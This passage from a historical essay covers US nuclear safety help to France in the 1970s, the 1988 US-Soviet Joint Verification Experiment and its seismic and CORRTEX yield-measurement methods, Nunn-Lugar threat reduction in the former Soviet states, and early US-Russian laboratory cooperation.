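The officials who had to carry out the idea were less confident than he was. James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, told Galley that the Americans could probably give negative guidance without legal trouble but that it was "a delicate matter". The law let the president share Restricted Data with an ally only after determining that sharing it posed no unreasonable risk and that the ally contributed substantially to mutual defense. The Pentagon did not want to proceed without that determination. Schlesinger saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a smaller obstacle, which makes sense because the treaty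 counts France as a nuclear-weapon state.

By 1975 the White House had become more cautious about helping with warhead design. In *329. Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told President Ford that such help would require a formal program approved by Congress, and he advised leaving it aside. His aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told the French that autumn that the White House had given no assurance of negative guidance on the trigger, because it might violate the Act. Kissinger had described negative guidance as lawful in 1973, but the records now open do not show that he ever obtained clear approval for it.

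### What each side gained

The results Foster listed in August 1973 mostly concerned missiles. American advice had helped the French bond propellant to its casing, make submarine gyroscopes more reliable, stop corrosion in nitrogen tanks and fix faulty connectors. It had also eased French worries about a missile launching accidentally inside a submarine. Such improvements served both halves of the always/never rule, and officials could not easily have separated the safety advice from the rest. In 1976 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld estimated that timely American help could save France up to three to five years and considerable expense (Rumsfeld, in *336. Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*).

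Washington wanted influence in return. Nixon told Pompidou in June 1973 that his offer carried no "political price". Two months later, Kissinger told Schlesinger that he wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him little. Kissinger feared that the European Community would unite against the United States, and he hoped that nuclear help would draw France away from its partners and keep it level with Britain.

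Safety help suffered from being part of this bargain. After France and the United States quarreled over the Middle East war of October 1973, the Pentagon planned to slow the safety program along with the missile program, even though the quarrel had not reduced the risk of an accident with a French weapon. Talks continued nonetheless.

### Keeping it secret

The Joint Committee knew about the safety talks, but Kissinger wanted to keep the new work within limits that would not require him to submit it to Congress. If France used American underground test facilities, he would tell a few members about that and nothing else. He ran the program from the White House and kept the State Department out of it. The Pentagon kept a single file, in Wickham's office, and Galley promised to leave no written record of the help France received.

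The French also had to hide from their own engineers that the advice was American. Galley planned to present it as conclusions from France's latest tests, and suggested that he could otherwise credit a good intelligence service. The Americans kept the British informed about the safety talks, despite having agreed with France that neither side would tell third parties.

Secrecy made the policy harder to carry out. Kissinger had encouraged the French to expect an advanced American computer for weapon design, and they ordered one. In 1975 export licensing officials held up the sale because the only guidance they had, the 1964 order and an earlier exchange of letters with the French, ruled out such computers. Meanwhile, IBM, a competitor of the manufacturer, had heard about the deal and complained that the government had told it such sales were forbidden.

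### What remains disputed

The White House responded to Ullman in May 1989 by saying that the cooperation was lawful and rested on a 1961 agreement with France, expanded in 1985 to cover classified information on safety, security and reliability. It called the arrangement confidential but not covert, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The French Defense Ministry confirmed that it had received technical help but denied that its forces depended on foreign technology (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989)). Even if both statements are true, they don't settle whether negative guidance on warheads broke the law.

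The open records also do not establish when the French received that guidance. They show the request, the offer and the retreat of 1975. Ullman's sources thought collaboration probably peaked later, under President Carter. The WMD Junction article *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president in those years, mentioned the technique in his 1991 memoirs. French law keeps the French records closed. Even complete files might not be enough, because the officials Ullman interviewed doubted that anyone knew what American scientists had told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk.

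## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device underground while scientists from the other country measured its power. The two tests, known together as the Joint Verification Experiment, gave the countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together. The superpowers signed an agreement for the tests and let reporters cover the first one, whereas Kissinger and Galley had tried to keep the help to France off paper. The tests had the narrow purpose of settling an argument about how to measure a nuclear explosion from a distance.

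### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. That is the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima explosion. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary Schlesinger insisted on 150. Distant seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with what the American laboratories wanted to test than with verification. The limit took effect in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger weapons first.

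The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, though both governments said they were observing it. President Carter preferred to pursue a complete test ban, and President Reagan wanted better ways to check Soviet yields. The delay made checking harder because each side was supposed to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct part of its test sites only on ratification. Senators hesitated because they doubted that Americans could measure Soviet tests well, though these data would have improved the measurements. The data would not have satisfied everyone, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

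### How a seismic magnitude becomes a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior and usually reach a seismic station before any others. From them seismologists calculate a magnitude:

*m* = log₁₀(*A* / *T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometers, *T* is the period of that wave in seconds, and *C* corrects for distance. Seismologists average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a second formula:

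*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. The American government kept its own values secret, but it had derived them from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so an explosion of the same yield produces a larger magnitude there. American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island registered as 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula.

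Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, worked out constants for the Shagan River area of Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976. For the southwestern part of the area, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives

*m* = 4.483 + 0.787 log₁₀ *Y*.

He took magnitudes there to be 0.351 higher than in Nevada for the same yield. Subtracting that difference gives an approximate line for Nevada:

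*m* = 4.132 + 0.787 log₁₀ *Y*.

Suppose that stations around the world record a magnitude of 6.2.

- At Shagan River, log₁₀ *Y* = (6.2 − 4.483) / 0.787 = 2.18, so the yield is about 152 kilotons.
- In Nevada, log₁₀ *Y* = (6.2 − 4.132) / 0.787 = 2.63, so the yield is about 424 kilotons.

An analyst who applied the Nevada line to a Soviet test at the legal limit would therefore estimate its yield at almost three times that limit.

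Something like this happened in 1976, when the Air Force center that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well over the limit. The Carter administration later protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed to correct for the difference between the sites, but by only about half as much as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. On Sykes's line, a 152-kiloton explosion would still be estimated at about 254 kilotons with half the correction.

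The Alaskan explosion had shown that the effect was real nine years before the two countries signed the treaty, but critics of the treaty thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that tests of about 300 kilotons had become legal on paper. The US government raised the correction several times over the next decade on the advice of its scientific panels, but kept accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s.

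### Whether the Soviet Union had cheated

Even with the right correction, individual estimates scatter. In the 1970s American officials gave seismic estimates an uncertainty factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been twice the legal limit, which was possible but very unlikely. A 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and if the errors are random, the chance of this happening in two such tests is about one in 1,600. A government could not have counted on the error to hide cheating.

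The pattern over many tests is more informative than any single estimate. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put roughly as many American tests over the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had already blamed the charges of cheating on failure to allow properly for geology. Sykes later found five tests at Shagan River with estimates from 157 to 170 kilotons, all close enough to the limit to be consistent with compliance, though he could not rule out an excess of about 10 percent.

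The largest explosions in Kazakhstan did become markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, which looked as if Soviet designers had obeyed the limit at first and then stopped. But they may instead have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic.

### The private seismic project

The best way to reduce the doubt was to put seismic stations near the Soviet test site and record explosions of known size. In 1979 the United States proposed a first step, an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and new American controls on technology exports blocked shipment of the equipment.

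Private scientists moved faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the partners soon set up three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviet side also set off chemical explosions of known size nearby, and one station recorded a blast of about ten tons from 255 kilometers away. According to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*, scientists exploded ten tons of TNT under the Black Rock Desert in Nevada on 29 April 1988. This was apparently the American counterpart to the Soviet explosions.

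The project showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments close to its most sensitive test site. It involved no weapons laboratory, and seismometers reveal little about a warhead beyond its yield, so it was easier to arrange than anything the governments were considering. Members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in 1987, but the White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey set up a longer-lasting network with the Soviet Academy.

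### How CORRTEX measures an explosion

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave in the rock next to the bomb. Engineers drill a second hole about ten meters from the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it, to below the bomb's depth. The shock wave crushes and shorts the cable at a point that moves upward as the wave expands. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the length of cable still intact. Analysts use that length and the position of the hole to calculate the radius of the shock wave at each moment.

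A larger bomb drives a faster shock wave. A formula that Los Alamos fitted to past explosions gives the radius *R* in meters after *t* milliseconds for a yield of *W* kilotons. In simplified form it is

*R* = 6.29 × *W*⁰·¹⁷⁵ × *t*⁰·⁴⁷⁵.

After one millisecond the radius is 14.1 meters for a 100-kiloton explosion and 15.1 meters for a 150-kiloton one, so an error of one meter in the cable's position changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. Engineers therefore survey the hole with laser or gyroscopic instruments.

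The yield estimate also depends on which data are used. For a 150-kiloton explosion, the formula is reliable only between about 0.5 and 2.6 milliseconds after detonation, when shock waves expand at similar rates in the rocks where the Americans had tested. For a 62-kiloton American explosion in granite, a wide interval of data gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a better-chosen interval gave 60. The administration predicted an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons at Soviet sites, but it had tried the method with a separate cable hole only four times, all in Nevada.

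### The two tests

Specialists from the weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987. At their Washington summit that December, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to design a joint experiment. Their foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. Each country would explode one device of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site, and both countries would measure each yield on site.

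The Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, was on 17 August. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records that Viktor Mikhailov led the Soviet technical team, which included Nikolai Voloshin from Snezhinsk and Ryurik Trunin from Sarov. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, which had built the device, sat across the control room from them. He told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that he had worried about an embarrassing 200-kiloton explosion, and even more about a dud. A failure in front of Soviet scientists would have cast doubt on whether any weapon in the American arsenal would always work when ordered, as the always/never rule requires.

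The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with American scientists present. Neither government had published official yields by the end of 1991, but newspapers obtained several of the measurements.

| Test | Measurement | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | American CORRTEX | 155–163 |
| Nevada | Soviet distant seismic stations | 140 |
| Semipalatinsk | American on-site shock-wave measurement | 115 |
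| Semipalatinsk | Soviet on-site shock-wave measurement | 122 |
| Semipalatinsk | Distant seismic stations, as analyzed by Sykes and Ekström | 113 |

Taken at face value, the American instrument's reading of 155 kilotons meant that the United States had violated the treaty, as TASS, the Soviet news agency, pointed out. The State Department replied that the test had conformed to the treaty. It was probably right, since an uncertainty factor of 1.3 gives a range of about 119 to 202 kilotons. But the same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests that Washington had been calling likely violations.

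The three yield estimates for the Semipalatinsk test differed by only about 8 percent. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, made the seismic estimate with calibration curves from their earlier work, so they had not adjusted their method to fit this explosion. One test at each site could not establish how accurate any method was, but the close agreement at Semipalatinsk made a large undetected error less likely.

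### Inspecting the equipment and protecting the designs

The visitors had to see enough to trust the measurement without learning how the device worked. They had good reason to look closely. Placing the bomb at one end of a long canister can change its apparent yield by a factor of three or four, and a badly placed cable may register only part of the explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment, writing a few months before the tests, described the checks that a reliable measurement would need:

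- limits on the length of the canister and the width of the hole
- rock samples from the holes
- a check on how deep the bomb sits
- observers at the lowering of the canister and the filling of the hole

The observers would examine only the outside of the canister. A photograph from August 1988 shows Soviet and American specialists standing beside the Semipalatinsk container before it went into the ground.

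Even the outside of a test device could be revealing, particularly if it was an experimental weapon surrounded by complicated instruments. Visitors who spent some ten weeks at a site could also learn from watching the preparations. The CORRTEX cable posed a subtler risk because it picks up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed record of that pulse would reveal sensitive details of the device's design and performance. CORRTEX uses the pulse only to mark the moment of detonation, so American engineers built the recorder not to capture the rest. The United States could insist that Soviet equipment in Nevada meet the same standard.

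Engineers settled in advance what the instrument could record, and each side could inspect it, so this approach did not depend on an adviser's judgment as negative guidance did. After the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

The two sides had exchanged the yields of five past tests at each site, but the American government refused to release the Soviet figures to the public. Private groups sued for them, and a witness from the Natural Resources Defense Council testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him the Soviet side favored publication. A court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. American seismologists outside the government therefore went without figures that would have helped them calibrate their methods.

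### Whether seismology would have been enough

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. The office's estimates of the methods' uncertainty for tests well above 50 kilotons show why calibration mattered.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, as officials described American capability | 2 | None |
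| Several types of seismic wave, without calibration | 1.5–1.6 | None |
| Several types of seismic wave, with calibration | 1.3 | A few tests of known yield |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 | A team on site for every test |
| Radiochemical analysis | 1.1 | Site access and possibly design information |

Once calibrated, seismic stations could measure every large test without visitors. They could also detect secret tests, which CORRTEX could not do because engineers had to install its cable beforehand. Van der Vink and Paine argued that some officials promoted CORRTEX because of this limitation, hoping to delay a complete test ban by spending years on a method that could not verify one. They quoted Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, as saying that opponents of a ban regarded the method's limitations as virtues.

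These critics had a stake in the debate. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the group that ran the private seismic stations. Sykes, who reached a similar view of seismology in research for the Air Force, had sat on the study's advisory panel. But later evidence supported them. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and for four of them seismologists also had readings of another type of wave from a station in Norway. The yields estimated from those readings were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures, which was the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

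The critics have a strong case against using CORRTEX at every test but a weaker one against the experiment itself, because calibration needs at least one explosion whose yield both sides accept. Sykes could calibrate without a known Soviet yield by using data from other sites, but that required the correction for geology that the accusers rejected. They were also unlikely to trust a yield announced by Moscow. An American measurement inside the Soviet test site avoided both objections, and the congressional study had itself suggested CORRTEX for this purpose.

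### Ratification and the claim that the experiment built trust

In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the George H. W. Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. That year the two governments completed new verification protocols, which provided for seismic monitoring and on-site shock-wave measurement. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates ratification to 11 December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the ratified rules never applied to a Soviet explosion.

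Several participants thought the human contact mattered more than the measurements. Mikhailov called the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the main result of the experiment. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director at Snezhinsk, said working step by step had built trust and the tests were key to all later collaboration. He remembered an American at Semipalatinsk saying he could not imagine going to war with Soviet people now that he had met them. Hecker's turning point came over steak and beer after the Nevada test, when a Soviet scientist who seemed unimpressed by its success told him the two sides should be doing joint science instead.

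These recollections come from people who later led the cooperation and had reason to trace its beginning to their own meetings. Gorbachev's reforms made both the experiment and the later work possible, so some cooperation might well have followed without the experiment. Even scientists who trusted each other still needed permission from their governments, which remained wary of each other's laboratories for years. The experiment's practical benefits are more certain. The scientists learned how to work at each other's most secret sites, and when the Soviet Union collapsed, Los Alamos scientists already knew many of the people responsible for Soviet weapons.

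## Cooperative Threat Reduction in the former Soviet states

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, four new states had nuclear weapons on their soil and little money to look after them. The United States responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, often called Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who proposed it. The program was much larger than any earlier American effort to help a rival with nuclear safety, and it mostly supplied equipment and services rather than knowledge about weapons.

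### The danger in 1991

*With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the official history published by the agency that ran the program, puts the Soviet arsenal at about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Treaty records attributed about 7,600 strategic warheads to Russia, 1,980 to Ukraine, 1,400 to Kazakhstan and 225 to Belarus, which nominally made Ukraine's arsenal the third largest in the world.

It was unclear who commanded these weapons. The 43rd Rocket Army had 35,000 men, bases in Ukraine and Belarus, and a higher headquarters in Russia. In January 1992 Ukraine's leaders asked the army's commander, General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, to swear allegiance to Ukraine. He declined because his army answered to a joint command of the former republics. As he described it, Russia ran the control and communication systems but could not move or dismantle weapons outside its borders. The other three states could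 not use the missiles but wanted a veto over what happened to them.

The people who guarded and designed the weapons were also short of money. In a July 1994 cable, the American embassy in Moscow reported that workers at Sarov and Snezhinsk had not been paid for three months and warned that this made nuclear theft more likely (National Security Archive, 2014).

### What Congress authorized

The U.S. Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction program in December 1991 as part of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act*, which also dealt with transferring American tanks to NATO allies. The act let the president take up to $400 million for the program from existing defense funds. It listed three dangers: an unstable division of nuclear weapons among the Soviet successor states, the theft or sale of those weapons, and the spread of weapons or know-how abroad. Congress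 later raised the limit to $800 million over two years.

The money could pay to destroy weapons, to move, store and guard them in connection with their destruction, and to set up safeguards against proliferation. Tying most safety help to weapons on their way out of service largely avoided the old worry that safer weapons would go on alert. Before any recipient got help with destruction, the president had to certify that it was committed to:

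- spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling weapons
- forgoing military modernization beyond "legitimate defense requirements", and not replacing the weapons it destroyed
- not reusing material from dismantled warheads in new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

These conditions were fairly loose. The president had to certify only that a recipient was committed to meeting them, and Congress did not define what counted as a legitimate requirement. Congress also told the president to seek repayment where he thought it appropriate, for instance in oil or minerals, and to notify it 15 days before committing any money.

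### The umbrella agreement

American companies had good reason to avoid this work without legal protection, since an accident with a missile or a warhead train could bankrupt them. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin addressed this risk in June 1992 by signing what officials called the umbrella agreement, reprinted as the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992). SSD stands for safe, secure dismantlement.

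Russia agreed not to sue the United States or its contractors for damage to Russian property or injury to Russian personnel, except in disputes over a contract. Russia also took responsibility for third-party claims over acts that Americans or their contractors carried out as part of their official duties. If an American contractor's crane dropped a missile and the fuel killed people nearby, Russia would bear the cost. Contractors also paid no Russian taxes or customs duties. Russia could not pass the equipment it received to anyone else or use it for another purpose without written American consent. American officials could inspect how the equipment was used, and the related records, until three years after the agreement ended.

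Russia received no matching right to inspect American sites, although access for the 1988 tests had been reciprocal. The Russian government could tolerate this when it badly needed the help, but less so once it recovered. When the two governments extended the agreement in 2006, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend Threat Reduction Authority* noted that Russian officials had been complaining for several years that the terms favored the United States. The agreement expired in June 2013.

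### How a project ran

The program was meant to respond to requests from the recipients. General Yevgeny Maslin's directorate of the Russian General Staff was responsible for every warhead from the factory until its return for dismantling, and he thought warheads were most vulnerable while traveling by rail. In the summer of 1992, his officers and American specialists worked out how to make the railcars safer. That August, the two governments signed an agreement for up to $20 million, which covered conversion kits for 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars.

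Russia sent a cargo car to the United States within 90 days. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory used it to develop a prototype and kits with fire detectors, thermal insulation and intrusion sensors. In the fall of 1993 the Pentagon shipped the prototype and the first four kits to Russia. Maslin's staff watched demonstrations, Russian security officers inspected the equipment, and training began. A Russian railcar factory in Tver installed the kits between January 1994 and April 1996. The agreement had called for the kits by April 1994.

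Such agreements took a long time to reach. Bill Moon, an American project manager, recalled that his team rented extra hotel rooms in Moscow for the computers it used to record every discussion, and that the two sides spent two days a week negotiating the wording of that record. *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, a July 1992 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that seven months after the law passed, officials had yet to assign most of the $400 million to specific projects. Russian officials complained that they read about projects in the press and saw little equipment.

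American officials often insisted on visiting sites to confirm that the work they had paid for had been done, and Russian officials never liked it, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2014), a summary of a conference of specialists. The visits also let Americans talk with the staff and notice weaknesses that weren't listed in any contract.

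### Why the equipment revealed little about warheads

The first items the United States delivered were armored blankets made of nylon or Kevlar. It agreed in 1992 to provide 500 sets and delivered the first 200 that July from Army stocks in Europe. Russian soldiers put the blankets around warhead containers and vehicles to protect them from fire and gunshots.

An engineer making a protective blanket for a warhead needs to know what the blanket must stop and roughly how large an object it must cover, but not what is inside the warhead. A Russian who studies the blanket learns nothing about American warheads. The same is true of a fire detector in a railcar. The recipients could use this equipment after brief training, so supplying it required little transfer of tacit knowledge.

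The emergency equipment was more directly involved with the weapons, and included cutting tools, radiation detectors, and fiber-optic scopes for looking into tight spaces. A team that opens a damaged warhead needs to know how it is built, but the Americans taught the Russians to use the instruments, and the Russians could then use them on their own weapons in private.

Russia took the larger risk of disclosure, because the Americans learned how the trains that carried its warheads were built and protected. That information would be more useful to someone planning an attack on a train than to a weapons designer. Russia reduced the risk by inspecting the American equipment and having its own factory install it.

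Equipment outside the warhead also offers only limited protection. A blanket may keep a bullet from reaching the high explosive, but it cannot make the warhead one-point safe or stop someone who has the warhead from using it.

### What the program removed

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the following totals.

| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
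|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

A deactivated warhead has been taken out of service but not necessarily dismantled. The program also paid for better security at 24 warhead storage sites and for 616 train shipments of warheads.

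Removing the nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus took diplomacy as well as money. In Lisbon in May 1992, all three joined Russia and the United States as parties to the START treaty on strategic weapons, and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Nunn and Lugar publicly offered dismantlement aid to those that ratified the treaties. Alexei Arbatov, a senior member of the Russian parliament's defense committee, thought this offer helped win Russian support for the program, because Russia's main aim was to get the warheads back. All three states gave up their weapons. The aid made this cheaper for them, and the Lisbon agreement also gave Ukraine the equal status with Russia under START that it had wanted.

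Kazakhstan also had highly enriched uranium left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project and stored at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, an account of the secret operation to remove it, gives the total as 581 kilograms. Andy Weber, a diplomat, was the first US official to learn of the uranium. He and an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory saw it in March 1994, and tests showed that it was about 90 percent enriched, suitable for bombs. The plant also held crates addressed to Tehran that contained beryllium, another metal used in nuclear weapons.

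That October, 31 Americans began packing the uranium, working 12 hours a day, six days a week. They filled 448 containers in four weeks, and on 20 and 21 November two Air Force transport planes flew the uranium to the United States to be diluted. Removing the uranium was the simplest kind of nuclear security help, because the Americans did not have to teach Kazakhstan how to guard it.

Russia's own stock was far too large to fly out. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, by then the Russian atomic energy minister, put it at up to 1,200 tons, more than American analysts had expected. In January 1994 the two governments agreed on a 20-year sale of uranium from dismantled warheads, diluted for use in American power plants. Diluted uranium cannot go straight back into a warhead, so the sale helped enforce the condition against reusing warhead material. Meanwhile, the American weapons laboratories were starting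 their own projects to protect the material that stayed in Russia.

### Paying weapons scientists

Physical security cannot stop scientists from sharing what they know. The International Science and Technology Center, funded by the United States and other governments, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research to give them less reason to work for states such as Iran or North Korea. According to a later list by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, American programs provided civilian work for more than 22,000 of them.

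The best evidence that such grants worked is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, analyzed by Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They asked whether the scientists would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Deborah Ball described the results in a lecture summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Overall, 21 percent would consider it. The figure was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among those who had not. (Each group made up half the sample, so these figures average 18.5 percent, and the 21 percent presumably comes from a slightly different count.)

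The gap between the groups is unlikely to be chance. With 301 people in each, its standard error is about

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 301 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 301) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points, and the gap of 13 points is about four times as large. (The true error is probably somewhat larger, because the scientists came from only 20 institutes.)

It is less certain that the grants caused the gap, because they were not assigned at random and scientists who win foreign grants may already have better prospects at home. The abstract of a conference paper on the survey, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants had no such effect. That is evidence against the idea that any successful scientist would be less tempted, though Western grants may have paid better. The science center program also funded the survey, which was meant to evaluate the program's work.

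The survey also missed the warhead designers at Sarov and Snezhinsk, who mattered most here, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Among the scientists who did take part, those with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others.

A lower average willingness also gives limited protection when a few people can do great harm. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, could cause damage, and that the center could not prevent determined espionage. Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg. The Russian government closed the program in 1998 on national security grounds. Still, the feared exodus had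 not happened by 2000. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, found that few weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen.

### Three criticisms

Critics argued that American aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. Mikhailov's testimony in June 1992 gave this argument some support, as he said the first agreements would bring in $100 million and relieve the strained Russian budget. Supplying equipment instead of cash doesn't remove the problem, since a government that receives a free steel cutter can spend the money it would have used to buy one on something else.

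But aid frees only the money that Russia would otherwise have spent on the same job. If the United States pays $20 million for work on which Russia would have spent $5 million, it frees $5 million. The objection is therefore strongest for the destruction of missiles that Russia was already bound by treaty to eliminate, and weakest for extras such as insulated railcars. Even the missile work might have waited without aid, since the Russian parliament was slashing the defense and atomic energy budgets in 1992, and Russian requests for help rose after the ruble collapsed in 1998. The aid probably freed some Russian money, but much less than the United States spent.

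Another complaint was that much of the money went to American firms. Congress had intended this, since the law required officials to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible. The practice made the funds harder to steal and gave members of Congress a reason to keep voting for them, but it delayed deliveries and left Russian sites with imported equipment to maintain. Russian companies also received some of the money, as the Tver contract shows. In later security work, the United States mostly paid for equipment that Russians had designed and installed. One participant at the Stanley Foundation's conference said that Russia had only one company in the field when cooperation began and dozens by 2014.

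Another possible criticism of the elimination totals is that they include weapons due for retirement anyway. Most Soviet warheads dated from the mid-1970s, and by the early 1990s the rocket forces were replacing 1,600 to 1,700 a year. At that rate, 7,616 warheads would have reached the end of their service in less than five years. Normally new warheads would have taken their place, but treaties and poverty kept Russia from replacing them all. The totals therefore count the weapons the program helped to eliminate, but do not show how many would have remained without it. The program's clearer contribution was to speed up the work and to protect old warheads on their way to storage, when they were most exposed to theft. The criticism does not apply to the uranium in Kazakhstan, which would have remained usable in a bomb for as long as it was in the plant.

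## Laboratory-to-laboratory work with Russia after 1992

American and Russian weapon designers had to tell each other very little to put armored blankets around Russian warheads. From 1992 they also worked together directly, with their governments' approval, which they called lab-to-lab cooperation. They began with physics experiments, went on to guarding plutonium and uranium, and by 2000 were discussing how to take old warheads apart without an accident. Much of this account comes from *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume collection that Siegfried Hecker, the former director of Los Alamos, published in 2016. According to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016), more than 100 participants gave testimony for it. Most of them wanted the work to continue, so their testimony is more reliable on what happened than on how much good it did.

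### Winning permission

In 1990 Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team at the 1988 test in Nevada, invited American weapon scientists to Sarov. They came home with proposals for joint research and an invitation for Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore. Hecker recalls in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* that he made little headway in Washington until the second half of 1991, when President Bush began to worry that Soviet weapon scientists would take their knowledge abroad. That November William Dunlop, who ran treaty verification at Livermore, sent officials a paper suggesting that joint science could reduce this danger (included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Early Lab-to-Lab in Five Documents*). Energy Secretary James Watkins then approved an exchange of visits.

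The Russian directors visited first. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dennis Erickson Interview* shows them at Los Alamos on 12 February 1992. Hecker, Nuckolls and four colleagues landed at Sarov on 23 February. Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb program, who was almost 88, had waited for them in the cold beside the runway. Sandia's director did not go because his invitation had arrived late and his managers thought the trip politically risky when many in Congress already resented the laboratories.

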